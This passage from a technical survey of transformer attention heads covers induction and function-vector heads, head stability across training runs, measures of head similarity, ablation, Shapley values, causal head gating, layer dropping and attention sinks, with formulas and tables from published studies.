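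In seven of 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%, which in a model with 1,024 heads would be one to three heads out of 20. The two scores are still related. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In a model with 384 heads, that is roughly 20th to 38th, well above average but outside the seven or eight heads that make the 2% cutoff. A looser cutoff would therefore give both labels to many more heads.

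The ablations separate the two groups better than the cutoff does. Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse, and measured how accurately the model completed tasks from ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, whereas removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially.

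The result depends on how one measures in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads therefore still matter in large models, but the experiment suggests that earlier studies overstated their role in learning tasks from examples.

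In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads only after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may still perform induction alongside other functions, and their induction scores may have fallen because their attention became more varied. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy. This shows that such heads matter without induction, but some of the heads that changed could still perform both functions.

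Their finding may also help explain the turnover Xu saw. Xu's six roles do not include function-vector heads, so a head that switched from induction to carrying task information would seem to lose its role.

Even for heads that carry a task or concept, the choice of test can change which heads are identified. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by their causal effect on the answer and, separately, by how consistently they represented a concept when the question format changed. The two rankings favoured similar layers but shared almost none of their top 20 heads. This seems to be a general problem with labels for heads, because two reasonable tests of a function can pick out different heads, even in the same part of the model.

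### Training the same model again

The architecture alone does not determine which head does what, because the arrangement can change when a model is retrained from a new random seed. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter story model six times, and every run learned to retrieve the codeword. Xu's ranking picked out four to six heads in each run. These heads were all in the first of the eight layers in one run, and in the last three layers in the other five.

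Ablation confirms this difference. In the run that used the first layer, removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered final accuracy only from 99.5% to 94.1%. In one of the other runs, removing four heads from those two layers cut accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, while removing random heads there barely changed it.

Xu also argues that some heads are common to several runs because they have the same number. In the second run, removing the four first-layer heads with the same numbers as those that mattered in the first run also cut accuracy, to 25.1%. But the heads in a layer have no natural order, so head 3 in one run has no particular relation to head 3 in another. Xu's control removed heads only from the last two layers, so it doesn't rule out that removing any four first-layer heads would do similar damage.

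A larger study, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), avoids the numbering problem by matching heads on their behaviour. It covers 26 configurations of small GPT-style models. Of these, 24 vary in the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether the model has MLPs, and whether training used weight decay, with 50 training runs each. The other two are GPT-2 small with and without weight decay, with five runs each.

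To compare two heads, Bali and colleagues ran both models on the same 100 prompts and computed the cosine similarity of their attention patterns. This is 1 when the patterns are proportional and 0 when they have no positions in common. For a head $h$ in run $m$, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other run and averaged the results:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \ne m} \; \max_{h'} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\!\big(A_h^{m}(p),\, A_{h'}^{n}(p)\big)$$

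Here $N$ is the number of runs, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts, $A_h^m(p)$ is the attention pattern of head $h$ on prompt $p$, flattened into a vector, and $h'$ ranges over the heads of the same layer in run $n$.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average match score was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Other deep configurations had the same dip in the middle layers, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. For most heads, the best match was still at the same depth, but for middle-layer heads it was more often in a neighbouring layer.

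Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within each layer of a single run. Heads were most alike in the early and late layers and most distinct in the middle ones. The early and late layers therefore have both the most repeatable heads and the heads most similar to one another.

These two results are less independent than they look, because the formula lets several heads match the same head in the other run. If all the heads of a layer attended to the first token, each would almost perfectly match a head in any other run whose corresponding layer did the same. A high score in such a layer would show that the whole layer repeats, but it would be weak evidence about individual heads. Even unrelated heads score well above zero, because attention weights are never negative and the first token of a prompt can attend only to itself. This effect is larger on short prompts, which may partly explain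 why Bali and colleagues measured lower stability on longer ones.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, made heads more repeatable across training runs. Bali and colleagues added it by switching from the optimiser Adam to its variant AdamW. Stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but little in shallow models with MLPs. The models predicted text about as well as before. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so the researchers suspect that weight decay helps by keeping weights from growing. The architecture and data were the same in each comparison, so the training method also affects how similar heads are between runs.

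They found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it. This makes sense if the outputs of different sets of heads can add up to similar sums. But they measured similarity differently for the residual stream, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

### Which functions recur everywhere

The evidence is best for induction and previous-token heads. They appear in all six of Xu's models trained on ordinary text, and removing them harms the behaviour they are supposed to produce. Olsson and colleagues also saw induction heads form in language models of every size they studied with more than one layer. Self and first-token heads seem to be just as widespread, but there is less evidence about what the many self heads do.

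Successor heads occur in several model families and may be nearly as common as induction heads, but a typical model might have only one or two good ones. Function-vector heads appear less consistently across models. Yin and Steinhardt found very low scores for them in both Pythia 70M and Llama 2. Pythia 70M may be too small to have them, but size cannot explain the low scores in Llama 2. We have too few comparable counts of retrieval, duplicate-token and local heads to say how universal they are.

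A function can recur in every model without being tied to particular heads. Induction heads are common in the middle layers, where Bali and colleagues found attention patterns hardest to reproduce. Researchers recognise these heads by how they attend to repeated random tokens, but two heads that agree on those tokens may still attend differently on ordinary prompts. It is also unclear how much of the recurrence comes from the architecture rather than from the text all these models learned from, in which repetition is common and adjacent words are related.

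## How duplication is measured, and where the measures disagree

Two heads with the same label have passed the same test, but they may have little else in common. Researchers can compare the heads' attention patterns or weights, or remove heads and see what the model loses, but these methods often give different answers about how alike the heads are.

### Comparing attention patterns

Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Attention Redundancy*, compared every pair of heads in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. BERT learns to fill in hidden words rather than to predict the next one, so its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The researchers ran up to 1,000 examples from each of eight language-understanding tasks through the model and computed a 144 × 144 table of distances between the heads' attention patterns.

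They did this with seven different distances. Four of them compare two heads one token at a time. If $p$ and $q$ are the attention weights that two heads give from the same token, and $m = (p+q)/2$, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

$$JS(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \log_2 \frac{q_j}{m_j}}$$

One of the four distances is 0 when two heads have identical attention weights and 1 when they attend to entirely different positions. The other three compare the heads' attention patterns for a whole sentence at once. One of these uses distance correlation, which is high when tokens that attend to similar places in one head also attend to similar places in the other, even if the two heads attend to different places.

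Jensen-Shannon distance and distance correlation can give opposite results. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the current token. Their Jensen-Shannon distance is about 1, because they almost never attend to the same position. By distance correlation they are nearly identical, because in both heads each token attends to a different position from every other token.

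Bian and colleagues found the same conflict when they studied what causes similar patterns. They trained versions of BERT from scratch with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. As the dropout rate rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, the heads became less alike by Jensen-Shannon distance but more alike by distance correlation, so whether dropout makes heads more redundant depends on the measure. The average Jensen-Shannon distance also changed little, staying between roughly 0.56 and 0.61.

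Most of the distances showed more similar patterns between heads in the same or neighbouring layers than between heads far apart. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers*, also found that attention scores were especially similar in adjacent layers. Fine-tuning BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical changed the distances by only 0.035 on average.

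Sequences of random tokens produced nearly the same table of distances as real sentences. Bian and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT adds special markers at the start and end of its input, and many heads attend mostly to those. If so, much of the measured similarity has little to do with how the heads process words. Suppose two heads each put 90% of their attention on the end marker and the remaining 10% on different words. The cosine similarity of their patterns is 0.99, although they may be passing on completely different information. Jensen-Shannon distance is more sensitive to the difference, but at 0.32 it is still fairly low.

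None of these distances takes the OV circuit into account, so the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small would appear as near-duplicates.

### Comparing weights

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares the subspaces that each head's four weight matrices pick out, which have 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small. If $U$ and $U'$ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, the projection kernel is

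$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^{T}U' \rVert_F^2$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces, found by pairing the closest directions first. The last expression is the sum of the squared entries of $U^{T}U'$. The kernel is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 64 when they coincide. It is 10 when they share exactly ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular.

Random subspaces also overlap a little. The paper derives an expected score of $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a pair of heads that scores 10 would be far above chance by this standard. However, the paper advises caution with such comparisons because scores for real weights are distributed differently from scores for random ones, even for types of weights that seem largely unrelated to each other.

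To test whether similar heads have similar subspaces, the paper compared query weights with query weights, key weights with key weights, and so on. It used the classes of heads from the Mary-and-John circuit, with some additions, and ranked all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. On average, a pair from the same class ranked above another pair 81% of the time, so heads in a class tend to read from and write to similar subspaces.

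The kernel is much less useful for picking out duplicates, because so few pairs are duplicates. Induction heads account for only 15 of the 10,296 pairs. The paper therefore also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of pairs that are correct as one works down the ranking. The average was 0.047, far better than chance (about 0.0015 for induction heads), but most highly ranked pairs were not from the same class. Some of those pairs may share a function unrelated to the Mary-and-John task, in which case the test understates the kernel's performance.

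The projection kernel treats all 64 directions equally, even if a head barely uses some of them. An older measure from Elhage and colleagues, the composition score, gives more weight to directions that the matrices amplify:

$$CS(W', W) = \frac{\lVert W'W \rVert_F}{\lVert W' \rVert_F\,\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

Researchers mainly use it to find heads that feed into later heads. For this purpose, the two measures have a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs in GPT-2 small, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% by at least one measure. Part of this drop occurs because selecting pairs that score highly on either measure makes the measures look less related. But researchers usually look only at the highest-scoring pairs, so the choice of measure affects which connections they find.

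The projection kernel is limited because it compares the subspaces that heads read from and write to, but ignores how each head maps one to the other. For example, a head that copies days of the week and a head that turns each day into the next could read from the same subspace and write to the same subspace. Their value and output weights would then overlap completely, although given "Monday", the first head writes "Monday" and the second writes "Tuesday".

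The kernel can also miss known relationships. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the paper found little overlap between the output weights of the duplicate-token or induction heads and the key weights of the S-Inhibition Heads, the later heads that use their signal. A researcher using this measurement would find it hard to discover that the duplicate-token and induction heads play the same role despite their different attention patterns.

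Even very similar weights may not be interchangeable. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) predicted a model's weights with an $R^2$ of 0.91, explaining 91% of their variance. But replacing the real weights with the predicted ones ruined the model's own predictions, so the remaining 9% apparently contained something essential.

Weight comparisons are also harder to interpret in many newer models, where several heads share the same key and value weights. Those heads have identical key and value subspaces by design, even if they learned different functions.

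### Removing heads

Removal measures what a model loses without a head, so it is closer to what people usually mean by "redundant". Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove a large percentage of heads from trained models without much effect on performance. Voita and colleagues made a similar claim in the title of a 2019 paper, "Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting, the Rest Can Be Pruned". Neither claim implies that the removable heads are copies of the important ones.

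Removing heads one at a time can mislead. Suppose a model has two heads that matter for a task, and its accuracy is 0.9 with both heads or either one alone, but 0.1 with neither. Removing just one head doesn't change accuracy, which suggests that neither matters, but removing both lowers it by 0.8.

One way to divide credit between the heads is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It is the average contribution of a head over every order in which one could add the heads to the model. If $v$ is the accuracy with a given set of heads, then for two heads

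$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big]$$

Head A adds 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Head B also gets 0.4.

If the heads' contributions instead add up, each head alone gives an accuracy of 0.5 and both together give 0.9. The Shapley values are again 0.4, but removing one head now lowers accuracy by 0.4. The table compares these arrangements with two others, one in which the task needs both heads and one in which it needs neither.

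| Arrangement | Accuracy with neither, one, both | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Contributions add up | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Both heads are needed | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Neither head is needed | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one of two heads gives the same result whether the heads can replace each other or do nothing. The Shapley value separates those two cases, but neither it nor removing both heads can distinguish heads that can replace each other, heads whose effects add up, and heads that need each other. Telling all four arrangements apart requires measuring how much performance drops when each head is removed alone and when both are removed together.

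Testing every group of heads this way is impractical for a real model. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 17 million groups of four, and a function could be spread over more than four heads. Researchers therefore have to guess which heads belong together before removing them, usually from attention patterns or the heads' direct effects, and they will miss any group they do not think to test.

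The damage from removing heads also depends on the text. When *ElastiFormer* (2024) removed increasing numbers of randomly chosen heads from Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model, the model's predictions deteriorated at different rates on mathematics problems and programming tasks.

### Learning which heads to keep

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to guess the groups of heads. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to find gate values that help the model predict the right answers on a task. The model's weights stay fixed. Gates should end up open for heads that help with the task and closed for heads that harm it.

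If a head makes no difference, however, its gate could end up anywhere. Nam and colleagues solve this by adding a small pressure on the gates:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ increases as the gate opens, and Nam and colleagues clip it so that the prediction loss remains the stronger influence. They first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. Starting from those values, they fit the gates once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes them open, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them closed. This gives each head two gate values, $G^+$ and $G^-$.

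A head is facilitating if its gate stays open under pressure to close, so its facilitation score is $G^-$. A head is interfering if its gate stays closed under pressure to open, so its interference score is $1-G^+$. A head is irrelevant if its gate opens or closes according to the pressure, so its irrelevance score is $G^+(1-G^-)$.

For the pair of heads that can each do the job alone, this method should leave one gate open and close the other when $\lambda$ is negative. It would then label one head facilitating and the other irrelevant, even if they were identical. The labels might swap if the fit were repeated from a different random start. Two heads whose contributions add up should both be labeled facilitating every time, and two idle heads should both be labeled irrelevant. Repeated fits can therefore identify substitutes that a single fit would miss, but they do not distinguish heads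 whose contributions add up from heads that need each other.

Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each of four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three kinds of task. On the syntax tasks, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating (scoring at least 0.5) in a typical fit. Across the ten fits, 68 to 73% of heads were facilitating at least once, but only 0.7 to 1.5% were facilitating every time.

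If every head had a fixed role, all three shares would be about a quarter. If each fit instead selected a random quarter of the heads, about 94% of heads would be facilitating in at least one of ten fits, and almost none in all ten. The results fall between the two but closer to the random case. Many heads seem to be optional members of sets that are sufficient for the task, while a smaller number are almost always or almost never involved.

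On mathematics, by contrast, just over half of the heads were facilitating in a typical fit, and between 18 and 38% were in every fit, depending on the model. Nam and colleagues suggest that the harder task needs more of the network, which would leave fewer alternatives.

Nam and colleagues conclude that models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task and overlap little. This is good evidence against giving each head one fixed label from a single fit, but weaker evidence that the sets are copies of one another, because two sets could reach the right answer in different ways. Some of the variation may also come from the fitting procedure, for example when a head's score is close to 0.5. To check that the scores reflect real effects, they switched individual heads on and off. Removing the highest-scoring facilitating heads made the correct answers less likely, removing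 interfering heads made them more likely, and removing irrelevant heads changed little.

In another experiment, they fitted gates to stop the 3-billion-parameter chat model from following written instructions while preserving its ability to learn a task from examples. They fitted the gates on five simple word tasks and tested them on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. The model's accuracy fell from 98% to 92% when the prompt gave examples, but from 98% to zero when it gave an instruction. Someone who tested only prompts with examples would conclude that the model hardly needed the suppressed heads to make plurals, even though it needed them to do so from an instruction.

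### Dropping whole layers

Much of the evidence on larger models comes from removing all the heads in a layer at once. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, did this to make models faster. They scored each attention layer by how much it changes the residual stream. If $X$ is the stream before the layer and $Y$ is the stream after the layer has added its output, the score is

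$$S = 1 - \cos(X, Y)$$

They removed the layers with the lowest scores, then did the same for MLPs and for whole blocks (one attention layer and one MLP). *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) had already used a similar score to choose which layers to drop.

The table shows some of the results for Llama-2-13B, which has 40 blocks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, MMLU tests academic knowledge, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The last column gives the average of these and five other benchmarks.

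| Removed from Llama-2-13B | HellaSwag | MMLU | BoolQ | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.2 | 55.1 | 80.7 | 68.2 |
| 8 attention layers | 82.2 | 54.5 | 80.5 | 68.1 |
| 8 MLPs | 75.6 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 61.9 |
| 8 blocks | 75.3 | 53.8 | 56.8 | 60.7 |
| 16 attention layers | 81.9 | 48.2 | 79.2 | 66.1 |
| 20 attention layers | 78.6 | 51.5 | 76.9 | 64.9 |

On average, removing attention layers hurts the model much less than removing MLPs, but the difference depends on the benchmark. On MMLU, removing eight MLPs hurt performance exactly as much as removing eight attention layers. In Llama-2-70B, removing 16 of the 80 MLPs slightly raised the MMLU score, from 68.5 to 69.1, but lowered the BoolQ score from 83.8 to 53.6.

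Removing 16 attention layers from the 13B model lowered its HellaSwag score by 0.3 points and its MMLU score by 6.9. When He and colleagues removed four more, the MMLU score partly recovered. Some of those four layers may have been lowering the score once the first 16 were gone, so a layer's value depends on which others remain.

Measured redundancy also depends on model size, at least within the Llama 3 family. Removing half of the attention layers lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 75.1 to 73.3 for Llama-3-70B, but from 67.6 to 55.4 for Llama-3-8B. The claim that "half of attention is redundant" is therefore roughly true only of the larger model.

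Other researchers have found even larger differences. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely affected predictions. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports that removing attention layers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to between about 1,500 and 5,300 in three Llama-family models. The results probably differ because the papers removed different numbers of layers. *First Attentions Last* also reports the effect of removing attention blocks one at a time. Its example of severe damage, from removing the first block, is a perplexity of only 34. As in the two-head example, a model can tolerate losing any one of several parts but not all of them at once.

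Researchers agree more on which attention layers are easiest to remove. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) ranked them in several models and found the best candidates mostly in the second half of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 22 to 25 ranked highest whether the ranking used general web text or Wikipedia articles. The last layer may be an exception, since *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found that it changed the residual stream more than any other layer in two Llama 2 models.

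A stable ranking still doesn't show that the top-ranked layers duplicate others, because the score mainly reflects how small a layer's output is. If a layer adds a vector perpendicular to the residual stream and one tenth as long, $S$ is only about 0.005, regardless of what the vector contains. That small addition could matter a great deal if later components are sensitive to its direction. Otherwise the layer is dispensable, but it need not resemble any other layer.

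The published version of the study gives the clearest reason to separate low importance from duplication. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that attention layers were already redundant in randomly initialised models, which have no learned functions to duplicate. He and colleagues attribute the redundancy to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too similar, and small attention outputs. Each of these can lead a layer to change its input very little, even if no other layer does the same work.

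### From "can be pruned" to "is a copy"

Bian and colleagues came closest to testing whether similar heads can replace each other. They grouped BERT's heads by the similarity of their attention patterns on random tokens, kept one head from each group, removed the rest and then fine-tuned the model. On four of the eight tasks, they could remove 85% of the heads, leaving 22 of 144, and performance fell by less than 5%. On two others they could remove 75%. The results on the remaining two were less clear, which they think may be because the test sets were small.

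This result doesn't show that each representative performed the function of its whole group. Bian and colleagues fine-tuned the models after pruning them, so the remaining heads and the MLPs could have learned whatever was missing. They also compared the pruned models only with the full model. Without a comparison to models that kept 22 random heads, it is unclear how much the grouping helped. If the heads in a group were really copies, the pruned model should have worked fairly well without fine-tuning, provided that the surviving head's output was scaled up to make up for the others.

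A head can be removable even if no other head duplicates it. It may attend to an attention sink and write almost nothing, its function may not matter on the benchmark, or later components may compensate for its loss. Another head may also produce the same effect through a different mechanism, as the duplicate-token and induction heads in GPT-2 small seem to do. That head can substitute for the first, but the two would still need different explanations.

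Similarity between heads also doesn't show that any of them can be removed, because a model may need every one of several exact copies. Suppose two heads have identical weights and each writes half of the vector that a later layer needs. This is one way to get the pair whose contributions add up, where removing either head reduces performance by 0.4. The heads are perfect duplicates by pattern and weight similarity, but a pruning experiment would rate both as important.

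If the outputs of two heads in the same layer cancel out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one could do serious damage, even if their attention patterns and subspaces match perfectly.

A better test for copies would be to remove one head, scale up the other to compensate, and check the model's predictions on varied text. Copies that each write half a vector would pass, while heads that cancel each other would fail. An idle head would also pass, so the test would need to confirm that removing both heads makes the predictions worse. Researchers can also try to predict one head's output from the outputs of others. Both approaches test whether one head contains what the other contributes. A similarity score or the effect of removing a single head can't establish this.

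## Heads that write almost nothing: the clearest case of an architectural cause

Heads that write almost nothing on a given text are common in transformers, and they look alike because most put nearly all their attention on the first token. An attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention regardless of the text. A no-op head (short for "no operation") is one that attends to a sink and writes almost nothing. Of all the duplicated patterns, this one has the strongest evidence of an architectural cause.

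### Why a head needs somewhere to rest

Because its attention weights must sum to one, a head with nothing to add at some position still has to put them somewhere. It can put them on a token whose value vector is close to zero, but this takes a high score. Suppose 1,000 other tokens all score 0. A sink with score $s$ then receives this share of the attention:

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+1000}$$

A score of 6.9 gives the sink half of the attention, and a score of $\ln 99{,}000$, or about 11.5, gives it 99%. With 10,000 other tokens, a 99% share requires a score of about 13.8.

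A head could also spread its attention over tokens whose value vectors cancel out, but the cancellation would have to work on every text. Once a single token takes nearly all the attention, the others can't cancel it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound on the sink's value vector $v_s$. If the sink takes at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output has length at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

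$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

For example, if the sink takes 99% of the attention, the longest value vector has length 10 and the output has length at most 0.1, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.2.

Sinks are useful to heads that need to change the output on some inputs and leave it almost unchanged on others. A head that never needed to change the output wouldn't need a sink, because training could shrink its output weights to zero. Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to copy some random inputs and output zero for the rest. In the runs they tested, it learned a sink with a near-zero value rather than a way to make other values cancel.

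Heads in real language models also switch on and off. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) reproduces two examples from other researchers. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2 7B has varied attention patterns on code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia-like text.

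The first token is a convenient sink because it can attend only to itself. Each attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to it whatever comes later, which makes it easy to recognise. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that an early layer in Llama and Qwen models, usually an MLP, writes enormous numbers into a few coordinates of the first token's vector. When the next layer rescales that vector, those coordinates dominate, and the result is nearly the same whichever token came first. Heads can then learn queries that match this nearly constant vector. In the seven models they tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced these enormous numbers when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere.

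### A task that forces a sink

Ran-Milo proves that a sink is necessary for one simple task. Each text starts with a marker token and has a trigger token at a random later position. The other tokens have random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero.

The main theorem covers models with a single softmax attention layer. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error threshold below which every such model has a sink, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the model puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on the marker at every position except the trigger. The theorem applies to any weights that solve the task well enough, regardless of how they were trained.

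To see why, suppose a nearly perfect model gave noticeable attention to some ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero. The value vectors of those tokens would have to be almost zero. Large vectors couldn't cancel out, because the model must also output zero on shorter texts with fewer of those tokens, and removing tokens never lowers the attention weight on the rest.

Suppose two short texts differ only in which of these ordinary tokens sits between the marker and the trigger, and the two tokens have clearly different content. The correct averages then differ. But the model's outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's value vector they contain, and one can choose the two tokens so that this can't explain the difference between the averages. The model must therefore get the average wrong for at least one of the texts.

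ReLU attention avoids the problem because all its weights can be zero at once. Instead of applying a softmax, it sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the number of tokens after the marker. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task exactly without attending to the marker from any position except the trigger. In experiments on texts of 16 tokens, both kinds of model learned the task, but only the softmax models developed sinks.

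The theorem assumes an artificial task and a model with no MLPs and only one head per layer. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a sink at some position other than the trigger. This fits an experiment on a model with four layers of four heads, in which one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the marker while other heads had strong sinks.

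Two heads in the same layer could also get around the one-layer theorem. Suppose both average the tokens after the marker, but the second writes the negative of that average, so their outputs cancel. At the trigger, the second head attends to the marker instead, using it as a sink, which leaves the first head's average. Neither head then needs a sink at the positions where a single head would. In Ran-Milo's example of a model with two layers of two heads, every head still had a strong sink, so training may favour sinks even when a model has alternatives.

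### Changing the architecture

Sun and colleagues tested what causes sinks in language models by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing a few settings at a time. They trained the standard model on 100 billion tokens of text. They report each model's sink ratio, which is roughly the share of its heads that treat the first token as a sink.

Several of their changes add a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies what a head writes, so the head can attend anywhere and still write nothing. Qiu and colleagues had proposed such gates in 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use them.

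| Change to the 7B model | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| A gate for each channel of each head's output | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| One gate per head | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One gate shared by all heads in a layer | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| One gate per head, the same for all inputs | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Training loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |

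Most sinks disappear when each head has its own gate and the gate depends on the current vector in the residual stream. A gate shared across heads works much less well, presumably because it can't silence one head without silencing the others. A gate that is the same for all inputs barely helps, because it can't turn a head on for some text and off for the rest. We would expect these results if sinks serve as off switches for individual heads.

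Head size also matters. Sun and colleagues compared many small heads with a few large ones, keeping the total width of a layer's heads the same. The sink ratio rose from 11.0% with 512 heads of size 8 to 52.1% with 16 heads of size 256. They suggest that larger heads have more room to separate the sink's key from other keys. But if the ratio is a share of heads, the number of sink heads per layer fell from about 56 to about 8, because there were fewer heads in total. A design can therefore have a higher proportion of idle heads but far fewer copies of the pattern.

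The last two rows of the table are hard to explain by architecture alone. These models have the same softmax as the standard one, but Sun and colleagues trained them only to predict tokens that come late in a text. They argue that sinks let a head ignore distant tokens and rely on nearby ones, and that models learn this mainly from predictions with little preceding text. Some of the sinks may also have moved to tokens other than the first, where the ratio would probably not count them. The largest activations in the model with a ratio of 13.0% were ten times the usual size, so it was still processing some tokens very unusually.

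Ordinary training settings also affect how many sinks form. Lowering the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value cut the sink ratio to 18.6%, while doubling the amount of training text raised it to 63.3%. The softmax alone therefore doesn't determine how many sinks a language model has. But gating removed most of them with the same training text, so one cause is clearly that a head without a gate has no other way to write almost nothing.

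Other models give each head a learnable sink, a trained number $b$ in the denominator of the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score between positions $i$ and $j$. The attention weights can now sum to less than one, with the remainder assigned to no token. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use this design. In the example with 1,000 tokens that score 0, setting $b$ to 11.5 would shrink the head's output to 1% of its usual size without relying on the first token.

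A learnable sink doesn't always remove the ordinary sink at the first token. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, note that DeepSeek-V4 has learnable sinks but its first token can still receive substantial attention. One possible reason is that the learnable sink's score $b$ is the same for every query, whereas the first token's score can depend on the query, which gives the head finer control.

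Sinks also show up in newer designs that read only part of the text. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe one such model in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. Each group of heads selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens to read. Nearly every query selects the same early block, so the team had to split the work on that block between different parts of the graphics processor.

### Resting or broadcasting

According to Ran-Milo, Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they control how much information tokens exchange. Attention mixes information between positions in every layer, and too much mixing could make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. A head that attends mostly to the first token leaves the other tokens' vectors largely unchanged. This account, like that of Sun and colleagues, explains why a model would benefit from no-op heads, so it is compatible with the idea that these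 heads write almost nothing.

The sink could instead carry information by gathering a summary of the whole input, which every other position then reads. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast sink. Its attention pattern looks just like that of a no-op sink, so they distinguish the two by comparing what the heads write.

When every position attends almost entirely to a sink, the head writes almost nothing if the sink's value vector is near zero, but if that vector is of ordinary length, the head writes a multiple of it at every position. In the second case, the matrix of the head's outputs across positions has a rank of about one. Fesser and colleagues therefore measure both the length of the sink's value vector relative to those of other tokens and the approximate rank of the head's output.

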